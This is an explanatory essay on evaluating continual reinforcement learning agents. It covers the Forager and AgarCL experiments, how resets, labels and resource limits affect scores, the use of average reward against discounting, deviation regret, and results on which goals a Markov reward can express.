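In a test from *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), an agent gathers mushrooms on a grid that wraps around at the edges, and sees only the nine-by-nine area around it. Two regions contain the same two colours of mushroom. At any time, one colour in one region is worth 4 points and the other colour there is worth −2, while every mushroom in the other region is worth −8 or less. The regions swap roles every 250,000 steps without any announcement.

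The researchers stopped the agents' learning after 5 million steps, halfway through the experiment, and kept running them with fixed policies. The agents' scores fell. The frozen DQN and PPO agents could gather mushrooms effectively only in the region that had been profitable when learning stopped. A test that trained an agent, froze it and scored it before the profitable region next switched would not have shown this drop.

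Some agents did well without labels. The best learner was a version of PPO with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. It scored very close to a search program that was given the position and value of every mushroom. Even adding a fading record of recent rewards to the agents' input helped considerably. Methods for preserving plasticity reduced PPO's decline, and one prevented it, but agents using them still scored well below the search program. They could keep learning but lacked a memory that would help them navigate and anticipate the next swap. Tang and colleagues didn't test agents with labels, so we don't know how much labels would have helped.

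An agent with memory could exploit a fixed timetable by learning that the regions swap every 250,000 steps. In a harder version of Forager, each of four regions has its own kind of mushroom, whose value keeps fluctuating. When the agent has eaten 10,000 of one kind, a new kind replaces it. All versions of PPO, including those with memory, stopped improving early.

AgarCL often has no boundaries between tasks. As the agent's cell grows, it gradually slows down and its view widens. Tang and colleagues and Mohamed and colleagues therefore both left out methods like elastic weight consolidation, which need task boundaries. In an easier version of the full game, Mohamed and colleagues froze PPO's policy after 32 million and 48 million training steps. Both frozen policies did well at first and later collapsed, so a short test would have overrated them.

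### Memory and computation without limits

Agent D's owner could prevent forgetting by saving a copy of the network for every task. But if each copy takes up 100 megabytes and the robot learns one task a day, the copies will fill 36.5 gigabytes after a year. Storing every past experience and practising all of it again also takes more and more resources. An agent with unlimited resources can do well without being able to decide what is worth keeping or to use the same knowledge for several tasks.

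To test that ability, evaluators can set limits on storage, network size and computation per step before the run. With a limit of one gigabyte, the robot would have to start discarding or merging its networks after ten days. The limits must also be tight relative to the environment. An Atari game uses only 128 bytes of working memory, while the DQN network that played it had more than 1.7 million adjustable weights. A limit that allows a network of that size is unlikely to force hard choices about a single game.

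Running parallel copies of an environment is another form of extra computation. Many algorithms learn from dozens of copies at once, but a robot in a flat has a single stream of experience. Tang and colleagues cite evidence that learning from parallel copies reduces plasticity loss, so a test that uses them can hide plasticity loss that would appear in a single life.

The test software's memory use can also limit how long researchers can run it. *Jelly Bean World* (2020) introduced its endless grid as a testbed for never-ending learning. The software generates new areas as the agent explores, so it uses more memory and slows down over time, especially with agents that explore successfully. Forager keeps its memory use constant by wrapping the grid around, and it can run up to 100,000 steps per second. AgarCL is much more demanding, and a single 160-million-frame run of SAC in the full game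 took more than seven days.

### What controlled tests are good for

These aids help researchers find out why an agent fails. In the full version of AgarCL, DQN, PPO and SAC averaged only 4, 8 and 22 points, and nobody could tell from those scores alone what had gone wrong. The practice games narrowed down the cause. All three algorithms came fairly close to the human score on the square path with resets, so they could steer and collect pellets. They did worse when the cell shrank, and without resets they lost nearly all their points.

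In one version of Forager, valuable mushrooms grow back slowly in a distant region. DQN with a wide view visited that region whenever the mushrooms had returned, much as the search program with complete information did. It rarely went there when it had only a seven-by-seven view. DQN could learn which mushrooms were worth the trip, so the problem was probably that it couldn't remember a place outside its view.

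These experiments are convincing because the researchers ran the same agents with and without the aid. For a test condition $c$, the difference

$$\Delta_c = \text{score with } c - \text{score without } c$$

estimates how much of the score depends on it. For PPO and resets in the second practice game, $\Delta_c$ is 398, the whole score. A single result with the aid in place can't separate the agent's contribution from the experimenter's. Separate tests, each with a different aid removed, also don't show that the agent can manage without all of them at once. Meinert and colleagues accept such aids only in studies of individual abilities.

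To interpret a score, readers need to know what help the agent had. Hakhverdyan (2024) notes in *Accounting for Hyperparameter Tuning in Online Reinforcement Learning* that typical evaluations don't show how much data tuning requires. A published lifetime score should come with at least the following details.

| Condition | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Tuning | Number of candidates and seeds, length of each trial, rule for choosing the winner, and whether the trials used the test environment |
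| Resets | What triggers them, what they restore, whether the agent can detect them, and how often people intervened |
| Task information | Every label or boundary signal, and whether the policy or the learning algorithm receives it |
| Resources | Limits on storage, network size and computation per step, actual use over time, and number of parallel copies |
| Test period | Length of the lifetime, when changes occurred, and whether the agent was still learning |

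## Is long-run average reward a sufficient measure after all?

Suppose we fix the household robot's memory and computing time in advance, withhold resets and task labels, and let it work for one long life. We could still report its forgetting, transfer and skill reuse separately. But Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single objective covers everything that matters in those measures. The designer should maximise long-run average reward while keeping within a limit on computation per step:

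$$\max_\pi \, r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(\pi) \le C$$

Here $r(\pi)$ is the average reward per step, $c(\pi)$ is the computation the agent uses per step, and $C$ is the limit on that computation. If the running average does not converge, Kumar and colleagues use the lowest value it keeps returning to.

### What average reward takes into account

Kumar and colleagues complain that each of the usual measures for continual learners favours one kind of behaviour without establishing how much it matters. Average reward weights every ability by the extra reward it brings in later. The robot that had already practised three household jobs earned 7 points in its first ten hours of laying tables, while the fresh robot earned 5. If a similar new job came along every ten hours, transfer would raise the robot's average from 0.5 to 0.7 points an hour.

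Forgetting lowers the average only if the robot needs the lost ability again. If the owner gives the dishwasher away, a robot that forgets how to load it loses no reward, although its performance matrix shows a large drop. If an old job comes back, relearning it quickly can make up for having forgotten it. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language and picks it up again for a year-long project. Suppose the robot tries to fold one towel an hour and takes five hours to relearn how, succeeding half the time while it relearns. It then folds 2.5 fewer towels on average than if it had remembered, which is 25% of the work in a ten-hour job but 0.25% in a 1,000-hour job.

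The limit on computation matters because it forces the agent to choose what to keep. Kumar and colleagues imagine an agent that predicts electricity prices, which follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. A large network can learn both patterns and then stop learning. A network with room for only one does best by relearning each pattern when its season returns. The small network would do badly on a measure of forgetting, even though relearning is the best strategy for a network of its size.

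The researchers tested these claims on image recognition, with accuracy as the reward. In each task, the agent had to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels and labels had been shuffled by a fixed rule. The first rule came back in every second task, and each of the others was used only once. An agent that could store a million examples remembered the one-off tasks much better than an agent that could store 1,000, but their average accuracy was about the same.

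In a second comparison, one agent erased its network and its stored examples after every task. When tasks lasted 2,000 steps, it did worse than an agent that kept everything. When they lasted 20,000 steps, it did only slightly worse, because relearning took up a small part of each task. When the researchers shrank the network's layers from 1,000 units to 10, the agent that erased everything did better, because the other agent was losing plasticity.

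Forgetting can therefore be harmless or even useful, but these conditions favored it. The erasures happened when the task changed, and an agent would normally have to detect those changes for itself. The agents' answers also didn't affect which images came next, so a mistake couldn't leave them worse off later.

### A game with replaceable coins

Kumar and colleagues use a coin game to show how average reward can measure speed of learning. At each step the agent tosses one of two coins and earns 1 for heads. It knows that coin 1 lands heads 80% of the time. Coin 2 either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. If nobody ever replaces the coins, the agent can learn from a single toss of coin 2 which coin to use from then on. Its long-run average reward is the same whether it makes that toss at the first step or the millionth.

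Now suppose that before each toss, a new coin replaces coin 2 with probability 0.001. If coin 2 has just landed tails, its chance of landing heads on the next toss is only 0.05%, so the agent should go back to coin 1. But it should try coin 2 again eventually, because a replacement that always lands heads will last 1,000 steps on average. The table gives the average reward of agents that wait a fixed time after coin 2 lands tails, toss it again, and stay with it as long as it lands heads.

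| Steps until the agent tries coin 2 again | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 |
| Never tries again | 0.80 |

An agent that is slow to notice a good coin now has a lower lifetime average. If the replacement probability is 0.999, by contrast, what the agent learns about coin 2 is out of date one step later, so it should always toss coin 1. An agent that doesn't know the probability benefits from learning how fast the coins change before it decides how often to explore. The right amount of exploration is whatever gives the highest average, so exploration doesn't need a separate score.

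### The thesis that reward is enough

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made a broader claim in *Reward is enough* (2021). According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), Silver and colleagues argue that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as serving to maximise reward. On this view, designers need not give a robot separate goals for perception, memory and planning, because it will acquire these abilities if they help it earn reward.

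Even if this is true, it explains why abilities develop, not which abilities produced a particular score. The Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle were also maximising reward, but they did not need to learn to follow the ball. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) suggests that future work should examine whether reward can produce the right kinds of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

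### Early losses and late harms

Kumar and colleagues concede that average reward is unaffected by anything that happens in a finite stretch of time. If one of two otherwise identical robots repeats the same action for its first 10,000 steps and earns 0.3 less per step than the other during that time, it falls 3,000 points behind. Over a million steps, that loss lowers its average by 0.003, and in the limit it makes no difference. Likewise, a robot that once floods the flat, loses a million points, and then goes back to earning reward at its old rate has the same long-run average as one that never caused a flood.

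They reply that the limit on computation rules out such slow starters. To wait exactly 10,000 steps and then behave normally, the robot needs something like an internal counter with 10,000 different states. It can't return to any of these states later, because it would become idle again, so they are useless for the rest of its life. If more usable states always allow an agent to earn more reward, then another agent of the same size could earn more by using these states, so the slow starter can't be the best agent of its size.

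Kumar and colleagues present this argument as an intuition, not a formal proof, and it has little practical use. An agent with only 1,000 bits of memory has about $10^{301}$ possible states, so the gain from recovering 10,000 of them could be far too small to measure. The argument is also about the best possible agent, but evaluators have to compare real ones.

A second criterion can break the tie. Bowling and colleagues prefer one policy to another if, from some step on, its expected total reward is always at least as high. Under this rule, the robot with the better start ranks higher because of its 3,000-point lead. But when the long-run averages differ, the policy with the higher average still ranks higher. An extra 0.000001 points per step would outweigh the flooded flat, although the robot would need a trillion steps to make up the loss.

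Discounting has the opposite weakness. It gives early losses plenty of weight and late ones very little. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain penalty of 1,000 that lies 688 steps away counts as

$$1{,}000 \times 0.99^{688} \approx 0.993$$

A gain of 1 now outweighs the later penalty. If each step lasts a second, that penalty is less than twelve minutes away. With the discount factor raised to 0.999, the same problem arises once the penalty is 6,905 steps away.

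This is consistent with the earlier result that the discount factor doesn't affect how policies rank in an endless run, because that result averages the discounted returns from every step, including the steps just before the penalty, where the penalty counts almost in full. If the robot gets the same offer again and again, refusing therefore earns a higher average reward, because each gain of 1 leads to a penalty of 1,000 later. If the offer comes only once, neither the long-run average nor the discounted return at the moment of choice gives the robot a reason to refuse.

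### Judging a life that nobody can repeat

Bowling and Elelimy point out that nobody can estimate expected return by repetition in a world without resets. Averaging the many rewards in one long run avoids this problem only if the agent can get back to the situations it has left. Otherwise, the run is not representative, and a high average may reflect luck in where the agent ended up.

In their example, an agent must first go left or right, knowing nothing about either direction. Going left leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always plays rock. Going right leads to endless games of Go against a strong but beatable opponent. An agent that goes left by default will earn more than one that goes right and gradually learns to win most of its games of Go. The difference in reward comes from one blind choice, so it is no evidence that the first agent is better at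 learning.

Bowling and Elelimy would ask instead whether the agent is doing well in the situations it actually meets. They define a *deviation* $\phi$ as a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as always using one fixed policy. *Deviation regret* is the average amount by which the change would have improved the agent's prospects:

$$\rho_T(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1}\gamma^{i-t}R_i \,\middle|\, \phi(\sigma), h_{t-1}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1}\gamma^{i-t}R_i \,\middle|\, \sigma, h_{t-1}\right]\right)$$

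$h_{t-1}$ is everything that has happened to the agent before step $t$, and $\sigma$ is its learning rule. The first expectation is the discounted return over the next $H$ steps if the agent applies the deviation from step $t$ on. The second is its return without the deviation. The formula averages the difference over the agent's $T$ steps so far. If the regret approaches zero for every deviation in a chosen set, Bowling and Elelimy call the agent *hindsight rational* with respect to that set.

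Nobody can observe what would have happened under the deviation, but an agent that acts partly at random will sometimes do what the deviation recommends. Evaluators can estimate regret by weighting those stretches by how much more likely they would have been under the deviation. Bowling and Elelimy prove that this estimate approaches the true regret over a long life if the agent always takes every action with at least some fixed probability.

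The method may need an enormous amount of data. If an agent picks between two actions at random and the deviation always picks the first, only one in 1,024 ten-step stretches will match the deviation on average, and the evaluator has to give that stretch 1,024 times the weight. A matching stretch of 100 steps would practically never occur. Bowling and Elelimy suggest that other versions of the estimate could reduce its variability.

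They tested deviation regret on a simulated swimmer with the resets removed. They trained PPO with ten seeds for 50 million steps each. All ten agents learned for a while, but all had failed by 20 million steps. As deviations, they used copies of each agent's network saved earlier in training. Once an agent had failed, its best saved copy almost always earned more than the agent did. The agent's average reward would also have revealed the failure, but not that its network could represent a policy that would have avoided it.

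However, deviation regret does not order agents, as Bowling and Elelimy admit. An agent's actions partly determine which situations it faces, so an agent with low regret at rock-paper-scissors isn't necessarily better than one with higher regret at Go. They think an intuitive partial ordering may be possible, but not one that ranks every pair of agents.

An agent can also have no regret and still earn far less than it could. Suppose the household robot is in the kitchen, where it earns 1 point per step for staying. It would earn 2 per step for staying in the living room, but it loses 10 points whenever it changes rooms. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a long horizon, staying in the kitchen is worth 2, while moving is worth −10 + 0.5 × 4 = −8. Staying therefore causes no regret, although moving would double the robot's long-run average reward. Moving becomes the better choice only when the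 discount factor is above 11/12, so an owner who plans to keep the robot for years would want a high discount factor.

### Goals that no single reward expresses

When we judge an agent by average reward or deviation regret, we assume that the reward captures what we want. According to the reward hypothesis, we can always find such a reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, test this for *scalar Markov rewards*, which are single numbers that depend only on the current state and action. They count a reward as expressing a goal only if it ranks all policies correctly, and they prove that scalar Markov rewards usually can't do this for three kinds of goal.

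The first kind combines several objectives. A single reward can express such a goal only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of the objectives. Suppose an owner judges a robot by the worse of its results for cups and towels. One policy scores 10 for cups and 0 for towels, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 5 and 5. The owner prefers the third. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the policies' totals are

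$$10w_1, \qquad 10w_2, \qquad 5w_1 + 5w_2$$

The third total is the average of the other two, so it cannot be higher than both. Skalse and Abate prove similar results for strict priorities, such as safety first and speed second, and for goals with minimum standards, such as the hospital's rule of rejecting forgetful robots and then choosing the fastest learner. The only exceptions are trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the standard.

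The second kind of goal involves risk. Many people would rather have 5 points for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists explain this preference with a *utility* that rises more slowly as the total grows. If utility is the square root of the total, the certain 5 points are worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 1.66. The value of a reward then depends on what the agent has already earned. The first 4 points add 2 to its utility and the next 4 add only 0.83, so a reward based on the current state and action alone can't represent both increases. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, any two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable histories in the same order have the same return, apart from a shift and a change of scale. Replacing one Markov reward with another therefore can't introduce this kind of caution.

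Goals of the third kind, which Skalse and Abate call *modal*, concern what the agent could do. Their example is that the agent should always be able to return to its starting state. In a flat we know well, we could list the rooms whose doors lock behind the robot and penalise it for entering them, but the list would be wrong in another flat. For each environment there is a reward that expresses the goal, but no single reward does so in all of them unless the goal's dependence on the environment makes no real difference.

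All three results depend on requiring the reward to rank every policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is one desired policy, with a fixed action for each state, the designer can reward that action with +1 and every other action with −1. Skalse and Abate accept this but reply that agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. Evaluators also need a correct ranking of imperfect policies. Specialised reinforcement learning algorithms already exist for some goals of each kind, so the results don't rule out agents learning to pursue such goals.

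### When a reward does suffice

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories and lotteries over those histories. They show that a Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Completeness | We can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
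| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step |

If all five hold, the value $u$ of a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$ is

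$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The discount factor $\gamma(t)$ can vary from step to step and may equal 1, so the formula covers both discounted and average reward.

The conditions help identify the problem with the earlier goals. Suppose a hospital wants as many deliveries as possible but allows at most one expected breakage a day. Robot X makes 5 deliveries a day with 1 breakage, and robot Y makes 9 with 2, so the hospital chooses X. Now suppose either robot would sit idle on a random half of days. X would average 2.5 deliveries and 0.5 breakages a day, and Y would average 4.5 and 1. Both are within the limit, so the hospital now chooses Y, which violates independence. We could see this as a flaw in the hospital's rule, because it lets idle days offset risky ones, or as a reason not to insist on independence.

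The cautious owner with the square-root utility meets every condition except the fifth. A single reward can still express this goal if it may depend on the whole history, because the designer can reward each step with the change in utility it brings. In this case, adding the running total to the state is enough. Bowling and colleagues note that such a reward generally requires a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent or observer may not have.

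Goals about what an agent could have done don't fit this framework. If a door locks behind one robot but not another, and neither tries to go back, the two robots may have identical histories. Completeness is also a restriction. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals that we can't compare or can't measure on a common scale. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as virtues that may not be comparable.

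### Do the two sides disagree about the objective or the evidence?

Skalse and Abate's results concern the objective. If an owner has a goal that no single reward can express, even a perfectly measured average reward will rank some policies in the wrong order. Kumar and colleagues let the reward depend on the agent's whole history. This answers the objection about risk, but not the one about goals that depend on the worse of two average results.

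Bowling and Elelimy mainly doubt that the reward from one unrepeatable life is good evidence of how well an agent learns. They assume that the agent's goal meets the five conditions, so they accept that it can be expressed as a discounted reward. Michael Bowling co-wrote both the paper that sets out those conditions and the one that rejects expected return as the measure for continual learners.

The experiments by Kumar and colleagues also show how the objective differs from the evidence available to assess an agent. Nobody can run an agent for ever, so they estimated average reward from finite sequences of tasks, restarting the agent for each of three sequences. Such repetitions are not possible with the robot in the flat. They also found that one agent had forgotten the one-off tasks only by testing it separately on an old task. Its average accuracy was the right score for a world in which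 those tasks never returned, but it could not show what would happen if they did.

People who accept average reward as the objective can therefore still want other tests. Testing whether the robot remembers how to load a dishwasher helps predict how much reward it will get if its owner buys another dishwasher. Judging how well an agent did over its life also differs from judging its ability to learn. The robot's owner has no reason to care whether reward came from a lucky first choice, but a manufacturer choosing a learning algorithm for thousands of other homes needs to know how much of it was luck.
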